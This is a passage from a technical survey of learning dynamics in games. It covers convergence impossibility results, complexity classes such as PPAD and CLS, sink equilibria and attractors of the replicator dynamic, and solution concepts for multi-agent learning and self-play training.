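so player 2 wants to copy player 1. At a first-order equilibrium, each variable either has zero slope or sits at an end of its range with the slope pushing outwards. These equilibria are the pairs $x=y$ on a loop of six edges of the cube, plus the pair at its centre. Soleymani and colleagues prove that no continuous deterministic rule can stand still at all of these points and also draw every start uniformly into the set. This covers gradient descent-ascent with projection, and also extragradient, optimistic and momentum methods. Memory does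 not help if it has to settle in the same state at every equilibrium.

This requirement also rules out ordinary optimisation. A single player who maximises $\phi$ over the cube has the same loop and centre as stationary points, and gradient ascent with short steps raises $\phi$ as it approaches one of them. The set of stationary points as a whole is still not stable, because play that starts close to the centre usually moves away to the loop. The theorem does not apply to rules that are randomised, that jump, that move along the loop or that always head for one selected equilibrium.

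### The cost of computing a step

Players can always move straight to a fixed equilibrium, but nobody has proposed this as a way to learn because the players would need to know where the equilibrium is. Biggar and colleagues therefore ask how hard it is to compute a single step of a convergent rule. They call a rule locally tractable if, for every game and every combination of strategies, a computer can find the next step in time polynomial in the size of the game. Such a rule may still need exponentially many steps to reach an equilibrium, and it need not be uncoupled.

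Computing one step of the straight walk is as hard as finding the equilibrium, because one step gives a line that contains the equilibrium. With $\lambda$ as the position along this line, the equilibrium conditions of a two-player game become quadratic inequalities in $\lambda$, one for each action. Solving these and sorting the roots finds every equilibrium on the line in polynomial time.

Biggar and colleagues also construct a less obvious rule for non-degenerate games. It cuts the space of strategies into parallel slices and sends play in each slice mostly towards that slice's equilibrium, with adjustments near the cuts to keep the rule continuous. The rule points straight at the equilibrium if a game has only one, but almost never points exactly at any of them if there are several. If the rule could be computed quickly, a computer could therefore test whether a game has more than one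 equilibrium by drawing a random point and checking whether the line in the rule's direction passes through an equilibrium. This problem is NP-hard, so every problem in NP would have a fast randomised algorithm.

We need three classes of search problem to make claims about all learning rules at once. Every problem in these classes has a solution, which is easy to check but may be hard to find.

| Class | Why a solution must exist | A typical problem |
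|---|---|---|
| PPAD | a path that has a start must also have an end | find a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game |
| PLS | repeated improvement among finitely many candidates must stop | find a pure equilibrium of a congestion game |
| CLS | both reasons apply | find a point where gradient descent on a smooth function almost stops |

In PPAD, the path runs through exponentially many points, each with at most one way in and one way out. A computer can quickly find a point's neighbours, but following the path from its start may take exponentially long. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. PLS allows similarly long paths, but each step improves a score. Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani proved in 2021 that CLS is exactly the set of problems in both PPAD and PLS. Most researchers believe that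 it is smaller than either.

Biggar and colleagues prove that if a locally tractable rule converges to Nash equilibria in all games, and a computer can also evaluate a Lyapunov function for it in polynomial time, then PPAD equals CLS. Their formal version assumes that the computer works with a fixed number of digits and that play reaches an exact equilibrium after finitely many steps. The proof turns the rule into a PLS problem:

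1. Take as candidates all combinations of strategies that fit into the given number of digits. There are exponentially many, but finitely many.
2. Score each candidate by its value under the Lyapunov function. The rule leads from every candidate that is not an equilibrium to one with a better score.
3. A candidate that the rule leaves in place is a Nash equilibrium, since otherwise play that started there would never reach one.
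4. Finding an equilibrium is therefore a matter of repeated improvement, which puts it in PLS, and with it every other problem in PPAD.
5. A problem in both PPAD and PLS is in CLS, so the whole of PPAD lies inside CLS. CLS is part of PPAD by definition, so the two are equal.

The argument does not depend on the number of steps. Even a rule that took impractically long to converge would collapse the two classes if each step and each value of its Lyapunov function could be computed efficiently. Gradient descent on a single function has such a Lyapunov function, because evaluating the objective confirms that a step has made progress.

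### The Impossibility Conjecture

A convergent rule might have no Lyapunov function, or none that a computer can evaluate quickly. Even so, Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if a locally tractable rule converges to a Nash equilibrium from every start in every game, then P = PPAD, meaning that a computer could find Nash equilibria in polynomial time. They call this the Impossibility Conjecture. The converse is easy to show, because players who could find an equilibrium quickly could move straight to it.

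Biggar and colleagues also explain why the conjecture may be hard to prove. The arguments about the straight walk, the slices and the Lyapunov function are all black-box proofs, which use the rule's outputs but not the way it computes them. A black-box proof of the conjecture would have to find an equilibrium from a polynomial number of queries to an unknown convergent rule. They model this as a contest in which a prover, Bob, chooses the queries and an adversary, Alice, answers them.

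Alice answers each query with an exponentially small step in the direction given by a continuous version of the rule in Nash's existence proof. Bob could have computed this direction himself, so he learns nothing from the answers. Afterwards, Alice has to produce a convergent rule that agrees with all her answers. She starts with the rule that moves straight towards one fixed equilibrium and changes it only inside a tiny ball around each query point, where it blends into the answer she gave.

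The altered rule could fail to converge only if play cycled among the balls. Biggar and colleagues show that the equilibrium would then have to lie extremely close to a line through two points that Bob can compute. Bob could search that line quickly and find an approximate equilibrium, which no efficient algorithm can do for every game unless P = PPAD. So if P and PPAD differ, Alice wins. Proving the conjecture would require analysing how the rule computes its steps, and complexity theory has few tools for that.

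The conjecture was still open in early December 2026. OpenAI has announced a proof of a different conjecture about the same class, PCP for PPAD. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) still treats PCP for PPAD as a hypothesis and shows that, under it, certain approximate solutions are hard to find. PCP for PPAD concerns how quickly a computer can get close to a solution, and does not settle whether a rule whose steps take little computation could eventually reach one.

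## Stable sets and cycles as the outcome of a game

No known learning rule both reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game and has steps that a computer can calculate quickly. In *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game*, Papadimitriou and Piliouras see this as a flaw in the equilibrium concept, not in learning. They propose that the outcomes of a game are the states to which learning keeps returning, even after small disturbances. These states may form a single point, a cycle or something larger.

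The two drivers each earn 1 if they choose the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. Let $p$ and $q$ be their probabilities of keeping left. The game has three Nash equilibria: both left, both right, and each driver keeping left with probability 1/2. Under the replicator dynamic, play ends at both left if $p+q$ starts above 1 and at both right if it starts below 1. Only starts with $p+q$ exactly 1 lead to the mixed equilibrium, and any small push off that line sends play to one of the other two. Under the proposal, this game therefore has two outcomes, both left and both right. In Matching Pennies, every state is part of the outcome, because play cycles and small errors carry it from one cycle to another.

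Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, express the idea as a function from probability distributions over starting strategies to distributions over attractors, the smallest sets that draw in all nearby play. For the drivers, a uniformly random start gives each side of the road probability one half. This turns the long-standing problem of choosing among several equilibria into a calculation. Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025), in *Disc Game Dynamics*, make a similar case for evolving populations, where no individual reaches an equilibrium by reasoning.

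### Points that attract

Strict equilibria, at which every player would do worse by changing strategy alone, are always pure. A state is asymptotically stable if play that starts close enough to it stays close and converges to it.

*No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) proves that, except in a negligible set of degenerate games, only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable under continuous-time follow-the-regularised-leader. Earlier work had proved that strict equilibria are asymptotically stable. Volume preservation rules out asymptotic stability for interior equilibria, but the argument does not apply directly when an equilibrium leaves some actions unused, because the states near the edge of the strategy space correspond to an infinite volume of payoffs. For rules like the replicator dynamic, Flokas and colleagues therefore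 delete the unused actions. An action with probability zero stays at zero under these rules, so play without the unused actions is play in a smaller game. The equilibrium uses every action of that smaller game, so volume preservation rules out convergence there, and therefore asymptotic stability in the full game.

*The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) reports that Giannou and colleagues extended the result to learners who update in rounds, including those who see only their own payoffs. The result does not hold for every learning rule, since optimistic and extragradient steps with exact payoffs converge to the mixed equilibrium of Matching Pennies.

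### Sets closed under better replies

Many games have no strict equilibrium, so Boone and Mertikopoulos ask which sets of strategies attract learners. A set containing some of each player's actions is closed under better replies if, starting from any combination of actions in the set, a player who switches to an action outside it lowers their own payoff. A strict equilibrium is such a set with one action per player.

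For example, add a third action, Out, to Matching Pennies. Both players earn −2 if exactly one of them chooses Out, and 0 if both do.

| | Heads | Tails | Out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −2, −2 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −2, −2 |
| **Out** | −2, −2 | −2, −2 | 0, 0 |

Heads and tails for both players form a closed set, because Out would earn −2 and the other two actions earn at least −1. Out for both players is another closed set, and the whole game is trivially closed.

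Boone and Mertikopoulos prove that a set of this form attracts nearby play, with probability as close to 1 as desired, exactly when it is closed under better replies. To see why closure is enough, suppose both players almost always choose heads or tails. Out then earns about 1 less per round than the worse of the other two actions. Under multiplicative weights with step size $\eta$, the ratio of Out's probability to that of heads shrinks by a factor of about $e^{\eta}$ or more each round. Under projected gradient steps, the probability of Out reaches zero after finitely many rounds. Conversely, if a player could switch from some play inside the set to an action outside it without lowering their payoff, learners would not reliably abandon that action.

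Minimal closed sets, which contain no smaller closed set, exclude strictly dominated actions, whereas coarse correlated equilibria can include them. Each minimal closed set also contains a group of Nash equilibria that persists when the payoffs change slightly.

These sets can still describe play only coarsely. In Shapley's game, learners cycle through six of the nine pure profiles, but the cycle uses every action of both players, so the only closed set is the whole game.

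### The preference graph

The preference graph, the map of arrows described earlier, gives a finer description. It has a node for each pure profile and an arrow wherever a single player gains by switching. A sink equilibrium is a group of profiles in which every profile can be reached from every other by following arrows, and which no arrow leaves. Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta introduced the concept in 2005, using only arrows for best responses.

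In the game with Out, the arrows among the four profiles of heads and tails form the loop of Matching Pennies. No arrow leads from the loop to a profile with Out, since switching to Out would make a player worse off. No arrow leaves Out–Out. From each of the other four profiles, where exactly one player chooses Out, arrows lead both to the loop and to Out–Out. The game therefore has two sinks, the loop and Out–Out. It has three Nash equilibria. Out–Out and the even mixture of heads and tails each correspond to a sink, but the third, in which each player chooses Out half the time and heads and tails a quarter of the time each, does not.

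Every finite game has at least one sink equilibrium, because a path along the arrows must eventually enter a group that it cannot leave. A computer can find all the sinks in time almost proportional to the size of the payoff table, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Rescaling a player's payoffs or adding a constant to them leaves the arrows unchanged.

Papadimitriou and Piliouras connect the sinks to learning by adding small random disturbances and occasional trials of unused actions to multiplicative weights. They prove that play then ends up in a sink with probability 1. The proof relies on the disturbances occasionally being large, which happens because they are normally distributed.

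*Preference graphs* (2025), a survey by Biggar and Shames, reports that under the replicator dynamic without noise, a selection of actions for each player gives an asymptotically stable set exactly when no arrow leads out of it. For a sink of any other shape, its region is the set of mixed strategies whose random draws always land in the sink. Two-player zero-sum games have only one sink. *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023), also by Biggar and Shames, proves that this sink's region is the only attractor and contains every pure profile that can occur at an equilibrium.

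### Jordan's game

Shapley's example needs three actions per player. In 1993 Jordan gave an example with three players and two actions each. Apart from the names of the actions, it is the game from Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility theorem, in which three players stand in a circle and each wants to differ from the next. We write 112 for the profile in which players 1 and 2 choose their first action and player 3 chooses the second.

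If all three players choose the same action, any of them gains by switching. In each of the other six profiles, exactly one player chooses the same action as the next, and only that player gains by switching. The arrows lead from 112 through 212, 211, 221, 121 and 122 back to 112. These six profiles form the only sink.

As before, a player earns $a$ for playing its first action against the next player's second, 1 for the reverse and 0 for agreeing, but now $a$ is the same for everybody. At every profile on the cycle, one player earns $a$, one earns 1 and one earns 0, for a total of $a+1$. At the only Nash equilibrium, each player earns $a/(1+a)$. With $a=9$, the players earn a total of 10 on the cycle, the most any profile gives them, and 2.7 at the equilibrium. The ratio between these totals grows without limit as $a$ grows.

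Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2011 that, for a one-parameter family of payoffs with this graph, the replicator dynamic converges to the cycle, where play can be better than at equilibrium by an arbitrarily large factor. A small exception is that three players who start with equal probabilities keep them equal and converge to the equilibrium.

### A stability test for cycles

A game's graph may contain many cycles, and learners follow only some of them. The same cycles are stable under the replicator dynamic and under best-response dynamics, which is continuous fictitious play at a different speed. In their 2026 paper, Biggar and Papadimitriou use this equivalence to derive a test for both dynamics from the simpler one:

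1. For every action, record the total payoff it would have earned so far. Each player uses the action with the highest total. While play stays at one profile, all totals change at constant rates.
2. A player switches when another of its actions catches up. The waiting time is the gap between the two totals divided by the rate at which the gap closes.
3. The totals at the end of a stay are therefore the totals at its start multiplied by a matrix, whose entries depend only on the payoffs. Multiplying the matrices for all the stays gives one matrix $M$ for a whole lap.
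4. After many laps, the eigenvalue of $M$ with the largest magnitude dominates. An eigenvalue is a number $\lambda$ for which some nonzero list of totals $w$ satisfies $Mw=\lambda w$, so that a lap multiplies all of these totals by $\lambda$.

The cycle is stable if one real eigenvalue is larger in magnitude than all the others, and if its list of totals makes the players go round the cycle in the right order and spend a positive amount of time at each profile. This eigenvalue is then above 1. Checking these conditions takes time polynomial in the size of the game and the length of the cycle.

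In Jordan's game with $a=1$, we can calculate the eigenvalue by hand. After player 1 switches, its new action builds up a lead for two stays. Then player 2 switches, and the lead shrinks at the same rate until it is gone and player 1 switches again. So each stay is as long as the previous two together, as in the Fibonacci sequence. The ratio between successive stays therefore approaches the golden ratio, about 1.618, whatever the first stays were. A lap of six stays then takes $1.618^6\approx17.9$ times as long as the one before, and this factor is the eigenvalue. In Matching Pennies, where all stays are equally long, the eigenvalue is 1, so every loop repeats itself and none attracts nearby paths.

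Biggar and Papadimitriou also prove that every cycle that is a sink equilibrium is an attractor of the replicator dynamic, whatever the sizes of the payoffs. This covers the cycles of Shapley and Jordan, for which earlier proofs relied on special payoffs. A sink that is a loop of four profiles is a special case, because its attractor includes all mixtures of the actions involved. Cycles that pass the test without being sinks draw in many starting points at which players use all their actions, but they are usually not attractors, because some play at the edge of the strategy space leaves them.

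The test checks a given cycle but does not search for one. It is still an open question whether a computer can quickly decide if a game has any stable cycle.

### Where the graph misses a path

Every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains at least one sink, so the number of attractors is finite. Biggar and Shames conjectured that each attractor contains exactly one sink and each sink lies in an attractor, but the 2025 paper by Biggar and Papadimitriou disproves this.

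Their three-player counterexample contains a small game in which each player chooses 0 or 1, and everybody earns 1 if an odd number of players choose 1 and nothing otherwise. From 000, any single switch leads to a profile where all earn 1, and no single player gains by moving on. So no path of arrows within this small game leads from 000 to 111. Now let all three players choose 1 with the same probability $w$. The replicator dynamic becomes

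$$\dot w = w(1-w)(2w-1)^2$$

which is never negative. Play that starts near 000 rises towards $w=1/2$, and an arbitrarily small push beyond that point lets it continue to 111. The full game has further actions, which place 000 in one sink and 111 in another. Any attractor that contains the first sink must therefore contain the second, so the game has two sinks but only one attractor. Biggar and Papadimitriou construct a two-player counterexample too, with a longer chain of such steps.

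For two-player games they also give a condition under which a sink's region is an attractor. It applies to every choice of two actions per player for which exactly three of the four resulting profiles belong to the sink. At the profile diagonally opposite the missing one, the sum of the two players' gains from switching to their other chosen action must not be positive. The condition holds in all two-player zero-sum games, and a computer can check it quickly.

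### Rankings and laboratory play

When a sink contains several profiles, it does not determine how often each occurs. Papadimitriou and Piliouras suggest attaching probabilities to the arrows, for instance by making all the arrows that leave a profile equally likely. A random walk along the arrows then spends some share of its time at each profile. This share is a quarter for each profile on the loop of Matching Pennies and a sixth for each on Jordan's cycle.

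In 2019, Omidshafiei and colleagues turned this idea into α-Rank, a method for ranking game-playing programs. It treats the choice of program as an action in a larger game, whose payoffs are the results of matches between the programs. A random walk moves between profiles, and a switch is more likely if it improves the switching player's payoff. A larger α strengthens this effect. The method ranks programs by how much time the walk spends on them. Suppose that program A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. For large α, the walk spends almost no time on D and divides the rest equally among A, B and C. These results give no basis for ranking any one of the three first.

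In 2009, Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins proposed the time average of the Shapley polygon (TASP) as a prediction of how people play games with an unstable equilibrium and a cycle of best replies. The Shapley polygon is the path that players' average strategies follow on the cycle. In the 2009 model, players give more weight to recent rounds, which keeps the time they spend on each best reply from growing forever. The time average therefore converges to a single point, which experimenters can compare with the Nash equilibrium.

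Cason, Friedman and Hopkins ran such a comparison in 2010. They added a fourth action, called Dumb, to two versions of Rock–Paper–Scissors. The Nash equilibrium gives Dumb a probability of one half in both versions. In the version with an unstable equilibrium, the TASP gives it zero probability, because Dumb is never a best reply along the cycle. With high stakes, participants used Dumb less often in the unstable version than in the other, and played further from the Nash equilibrium. But they still used it much more than the TASP predicts, so the experiment supports the predicted direction of the difference but neither exact frequency. In a later experiment with continuous-time Rock–Paper–Scissors, the same researchers saw clear cycles when participants could adjust only slowly. The Nash equilibrium approximated average play fairly well, and the TASP accounted for some regularities that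 the equilibrium missed.

Learning models, unlike static equilibrium concepts, also predict the path play takes towards an equilibrium. *Pulse in collapse* (2023) reports a short-lived pulse on the way to equilibrium in a laboratory game, as its dynamic model had predicted.

### Objections to the proposal

Boone and Mertikopoulos's criterion for which closed sets attract learning players, like the definition of a Nash equilibrium, uses only the game's payoffs. The same sets attract players who use ordinary or optimistic multiplicative weights, whether they see all payoffs or only their own. The equivalence for cycles also suggests that the outcome depends on the game rather than the learning rule, though it covers only two dynamics. Play inside a set can still depend on the rule. In Matching Pennies, the replicator dynamic circles, multiplicative weights drifts to the edge and optimistic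 steps reach the centre. All three stay within the only closed set, but that set is the whole game, so this agreement tells us little.

A player who can predict how the others learn may also want to abandon its own rule, as the leader does when it steers a learner in Deng and colleagues' example. Papadimitriou and Piliouras reply that such a deviation is a new dynamic, which a sufficiently general convergence theorem would cover. They conjecture, but have not proved, that their theorem about noisy learning extends to a large class of rules. At a Nash equilibrium, by definition, no player has an incentive to deviate.

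The predicted set can also be larger than the set that learners' play approaches. Suppose player 2 in Matching Pennies has a third action, tails⁻, which counts as tails but lowers player 2's payoff by 0.2. Tails strictly dominates tails⁻, so if players start with some probability on every action, play under the replicator dynamic approaches a loop between heads and tails. Yet at heads–heads, player 2 gains by switching to tails⁻, and arrows lead from there to every other profile. All six profiles form one sink, and the only attractor is the whole strategy space.

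The cause is that an attractor must draw in all nearby play, including play at the edge. If player 2 never uses tails, it can circle between heads and tails⁻ forever. Biggar and Papadimitriou suggest a weaker notion of convergence that would ignore such starting points, but do not define one. Large games are also difficult because the graph has a node for every pure profile, and a game with 30 players and two actions each has more than a billion. For many kinds of game with a compact description, even basic questions about sinks are PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as every problem in NP.

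Learners can settle on an outcome that is bad for all of them. The only sink of the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection, and in the common-interest game with payoffs of 3 and 1, the worse equilibrium is also a sink. Nash equilibria can be bad for every player too, so both concepts need a separate measure of how good the predicted outcome is. Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta proposed the price of sinking, which compares the players' total payoff in a game's sinks with the best total they could achieve.

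By this kind of measure, cycles can be better than equilibria, as in Jordan's game, or worse, as for the drivers who learnt too fast on two roads. Czechowski and Piliouras point out that the welfare result for Jordan's game is specific to that example. They prove a weaker result for games in which each player has two actions and affects only the next player in a circle. Under additional conditions on the payoffs, the time-averaged total payoff under follow-the-regularised-leader is at least that of the worst Nash equilibrium, even if play never settles.

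## Choosing a solution concept for multi-agent learning

Critics of Nash equilibrium use results about learning in an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. A solution concept for learners should pick out outcomes that learning reaches.
2. Learning does not, in general, reach Nash equilibria.
3. Nash equilibrium is therefore the wrong solution concept for learners.

Biggar and colleagues recall that when computer scientists proved equilibria hard to compute, defenders of the concept replied that players would reach them eventually anyway. That reply fails if learners never reach an equilibrium. Papadimitriou and Piliouras treat a game as an experiment and ask how it turns out. They do not accept guarantees about average play as an answer, because an experimenter wants to know what actually happened.

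### Do learners miss Nash equilibria?

Learners do reach equilibria in potential games and, with the right update, in monotone games, so the premise depends on the words "in general". Its strongest support seemed to be *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* by Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), who presented their result as covering any dynamics that meet minimal requirements. But Biggar and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the theorem, point out that its proof needs both a degenerate game and a demanding form of convergence. For ordinary games, the impossibility is still a conjecture, and it concerns rules whose steps are easy to compute. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues find the failures of known rules unsurprising, since learners usually react short-sightedly to limited information.

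*Paths to Equilibrium in Games*, by Yongacoglu, Arslan and colleagues, proves a positive result about players who keep their strategy whenever it is a best response and may otherwise switch to any strategy. In every finite game, from every starting strategy profile, some path of such updates ends at a Nash equilibrium.

Matching Pennies shows how such a path can work. At heads–heads, player 1 is winning and stays put. Player 2 is losing, so it may move, and it switches to playing heads with probability 0.4. Player 1 would now do better with tails, and player 2 would do better by always playing tails. Since neither is best-responding, both may switch to the even mixture, which lowers player 2's expected payoff from 0.2 to 0. If the players had instead best-responded in turn, starting with player 2, they would have followed the usual best-response cycle. The general proof also uses moves that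 leave players dissatisfied, because the more players are dissatisfied, the more of them can change strategy.

Yongacoglu and colleagues stress that the analyst chooses this path and that it is not a learning rule. Players who search at random would almost never hit the even mixture exactly, though they could come close. So players of this kind can reach an equilibrium, but they may take very long to find a path to it.

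Some mixed equilibria are also reachable in the weaker sense that play which starts near the equilibrium stays near it. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) connects this property with weak Pareto optimality, which means that no other outcome is better for every player. Our two earlier examples fit the pattern. Play leaves the drivers' mixed equilibrium after any small push, and that equilibrium is worse for both drivers than agreeing on a side. In Matching Pennies, play that starts close to the equilibrium circles close to it, and no outcome can be better for both players.

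### What is the solution concept for?

Whether a solution concept must be reachable depends on its use. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, complained that researchers rarely said which problem they were solving, and that proving convergence to equilibrium was not a well-motivated goal in itself. They found five aims in the literature: computing equilibria, describing how people and animals learn, finding learning rules that are in equilibrium with each other, controlling a team, and designing an agent that earns a high reward when interacting with other agents. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, replied that the field is broader than this game-theoretic framing. Three uses matter most when choosing a solution concept: finding a strategy to deploy, predicting what independent learners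 will do, and measuring progress in training.

**Finding a strategy to deploy.** In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its user at least the value of the game on average, against any opponent. For example, in the version of Matching Pennies where player 1 wins 3 on heads–heads, player 1 earns 1/3 per round on average by showing heads with probability 1/3, whatever player 2 does. This guarantee holds whether player 1 found the strategy by learning, linear programming or luck, so for this use the equilibrium need not be reachable by learning.

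The guarantee does not extend to other games. A driver who keeps left because left–left is an equilibrium gets 0 against a driver who keeps right, whereas choosing a side at random guarantees an expected payoff of 1/2. With three or more players, even zero-sum games can have equilibria with different payoffs. Players who pick their strategies from different equilibria may also not end up at an equilibrium.

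A safe strategy also may not win. Shoham and colleagues describe a 2005 Rock–Paper–Scissors championship in Toronto with 495 entrants. An entrant who chooses each move with equal probability wins half of their matches against anyone. In a plain knockout, they would need to win about nine matches in a row, which happens about once in 500 attempts. The winner said he tried to read his opponents' minds. Shoham and colleagues therefore prefer a criterion with several parts. A learner should do almost as well as possible against a chosen class of opponents, earn at least its guaranteed level against everybody else, and do well against copies of itself.

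**Predicting independent learners.** A solution concept used to predict how independent learners will play should describe behaviour they can actually reach. If the learners have low regret, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, though this set can be large. Predicting the path of play requires the sets that attract it, which are not yet a practical tool for every game. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that a computer can quickly list all the attractors of the replicator dynamic in any game, and quickly work out which one play will approach from a given start, but neither conjecture has a proof.

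Prediction is harder when learners think ahead. In this game from Shoham and colleagues, the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down is better for the row player whatever the column player does, so simple learners end up at Down–Left, where they earn 2 and 1. But if the row player keeps choosing Up, the column player learns to choose Right, and both earn more, 3 and 2. The row player never plays Up in any equilibrium of the one-shot game, even a coarse correlated one, and the game's only sink is Down–Left. To predict Up–Right, we have to treat whole learning rules as strategies.

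**Measuring progress in training.** When a program is trained by self-play, its average payoff can be useless as a measure of progress. Garrido-Merchán ran multiplicative weights on Rock–Paper–Scissors with a step size of 0.1. Over 2,000 rounds, the payoff stayed at about zero because each player faced an opponent as good as itself, while the distance from equilibrium, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, grew from 0.036 to 1.20.

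Measuring exploitability would have revealed the problem. It is a useful measure even if the players never reach zero, but computing it requires a best response, which is difficult to find in large games. Researchers instead train an opponent to look for weaknesses, and if it finds none, a better opponent might still find some. For general-sum games, Garrido-Merchán recommends measuring how much a player could have gained by always playing one fixed action against the recorded play, which is the test for a coarse correlated equilibrium.

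### Learning rules in equilibrium with each other

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, criticise the assumption that all players use the same learning rule. The assumption may be reasonable for people, who are built alike, but companies that design competing programs can choose different rules, so the choice of a rule is a move in a game. Two rules form a learning equilibrium if neither designer could raise its program's long-run average payoff by switching to another rule, whatever the game's payoffs turn out to be. An efficient learning equilibrium also requires that, after a number of rounds polynomial in the number of actions and the required accuracy, both players earn about what a Nash equilibrium would give them and deviating no longer raises a player's payoff.

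Such rules exist for every two-player repeated game in which each player sees both players' actions and payoffs:

1. The players go through all combinations of actions once, which takes $k^2$ rounds with $k$ actions each. Both now know the game.
2. Both compute the same Nash equilibrium, using an agreed method of choosing one, and play it from then on.
3. If one player departs from this plan, the other stops pursuing its own payoff and plays to keep the deviator's payoff as low as possible.

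If a player deviates before the players have seen the whole game, the punisher assumes that every untried combination of actions would be as bad as possible for the deviator, and corrects this assumption when it turns out to be wrong.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these rules lead to mutual defection after four rounds. Brafman and Tennenholtz also define a version that aims for the highest total payoff and lets players pay each other. The players then cooperate and earn 3 each per round. A player who defects earns 5 in that round but at most 1 in each later round, so one round of punishment cancels the gain.

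These players reach a Nash equilibrium in every game without contradicting the impossibility results. They see each other's payoffs, so their rules are not uncoupled. They also have to compute an equilibrium in step 2, which is the hard calculation that a rule with easy steps would have to avoid. Brafman and Tennenholtz count rounds of play, not computing time.

If players cannot see each other's payoffs, learning equilibria of the efficient kind need not exist. Suppose the row player does not know which of these two games it is in:

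| Game 1 | Column 1 | Column 2 | | Game 2 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 6, 0 | 0, 100 | | **Row 1** | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
| **Row 2** | 5, −100 | 1, 500 | | **Row 2** | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

The row player's payoffs are the same in both games. The only equilibrium is Row 2–Column 2 in game 1 and Row 1–Column 1 in game 2, and efficient rules would have to reach each game's equilibrium. But in game 2, the column player can behave exactly as it would in game 1. The row player cannot tell the difference and moves to Row 2, so the column player gains by abandoning its rule, earning 10 instead of 9.

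Learning equilibrium gives designers a reason to stick to their rules, but only if the other designer has adopted the matching rule. Any Nash equilibrium of the game can serve as the agreed one in step 2, so the designers must still choose the same one before their programs play each other.

### Choosing among equilibria when interests agree

This selection problem persists even if all players have the same payoff and every step raises it. In the earlier common-interest game with payoffs of 3 and 1, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose the first action, which gives both players 3 if both choose it. The shared payoff is $3pq+(1-p)(1-q)$, and its derivative with respect to $p$ is $4q-1$, so each player moves towards the first action only if the other chooses it with probability above 1/4.

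If both start at 0.2, the payoff starts at 0.76 and rises to 1 as they settle on the second action. To reach 3 instead, they would first have to let the payoff fall to 0.75 or lower. Short gradient steps lead to the worse equilibrium from every start with $p+q$ below 1/2, which is one eighth of all starts. The step-wise guarantee holds here, but it ensures only that the payoff improves, not that it reaches its maximum.

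Random mistakes can move players out of a bad equilibrium. In log-linear learning, one player at a time reconsiders and chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is what the action would earn and a larger $\beta$ makes mistakes rarer. In a game with a potential $\Phi$, the long-run share of time spent at each outcome is proportional to $e^{\beta\Phi}$. The shared payoff is a potential for our game, so when mistakes are rare, play spends nearly all its time at the better equilibrium. But with $\beta=10$, players at the worse equilibrium need about 44,000 revisions on average to leave it.

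If players have separate payoffs, mistakes can favour the worse equilibrium. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag and 3 each if both hunt hares. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 1, while the other still gets 3. Hunting the stag is the better choice only if the other hunter does so more than two thirds of the time.

| $\beta$ | Share of time both hunt the stag | Share of time both hunt hares |
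|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26% | 43% |
| 2 | 12% | 85% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

Garrido-Merchán, who calculated these shares, presents them as a warning for cooperative teams. The warning applies to teams whose members have individual rewards, but the same learning rule favours the best outcome when the reward is fully shared. Common remedies for independent learners include starting with optimistic estimates and temporarily ignoring low payoffs, because the partner may have caused them by exploring.

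When equilibria are equally good, the problem appears only when separately trained programs play each other. Suppose we train pairs of programs on the drivers' game in separate runs, and half of the runs settle on left and half on right. Every program earns 1 with its training partner, but two programs from different runs earn 1/2 on average. Testing programs with partners from other runs is called cross-play, and it detects differences in convention that self-play scores do not show.

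Brafman and Tennenholtz have a simple solution for programs that follow a common plan. Both players choose actions at random for a while, and each records the action it played when the highest payoff so far first occurred. Since both receive the same payoffs, they record their actions from the same round, and afterwards they repeat those actions. If each player has two actions, the chance that they never try the best combination in 30 random rounds is about 1 in 5,600. The method depends on the players agreeing when to explore and when to stop, and it does not use gradual improvement.

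### Self-play and populations

When a program trains only against its latest version in a game with cyclic strengths, such as rock-paper-scissors, each version can win every game against the one before it without the program becoming harder to exploit. If the first version always plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again.

Policy-space response oracles, a method that Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, keep the old versions:

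1. Play all the policies in the population against one another and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Solve the game that this table defines, for example by finding a Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a new policy as a best response to the opponent's part of that solution.
4. Add the new policy to the population and start again.

If the population starts with rock, the first addition is paper. The equilibrium of the table is then to always play paper, so the next addition is scissors. The equilibrium is now the even mixture, which no new policy can beat, so the process stops. The exploitability of the three solutions is 2, 2 and 0, so it does not fall at every step. In a finite zero-sum game with exact best responses, the process has to end at a Nash equilibrium, because each pass either adds a new policy or shows that nobody can gain by switching. It may first have to add nearly every pure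 strategy. Garrido-Merchán sees the method's advantage in step 2, where the designer has to state which solution the training aims for.

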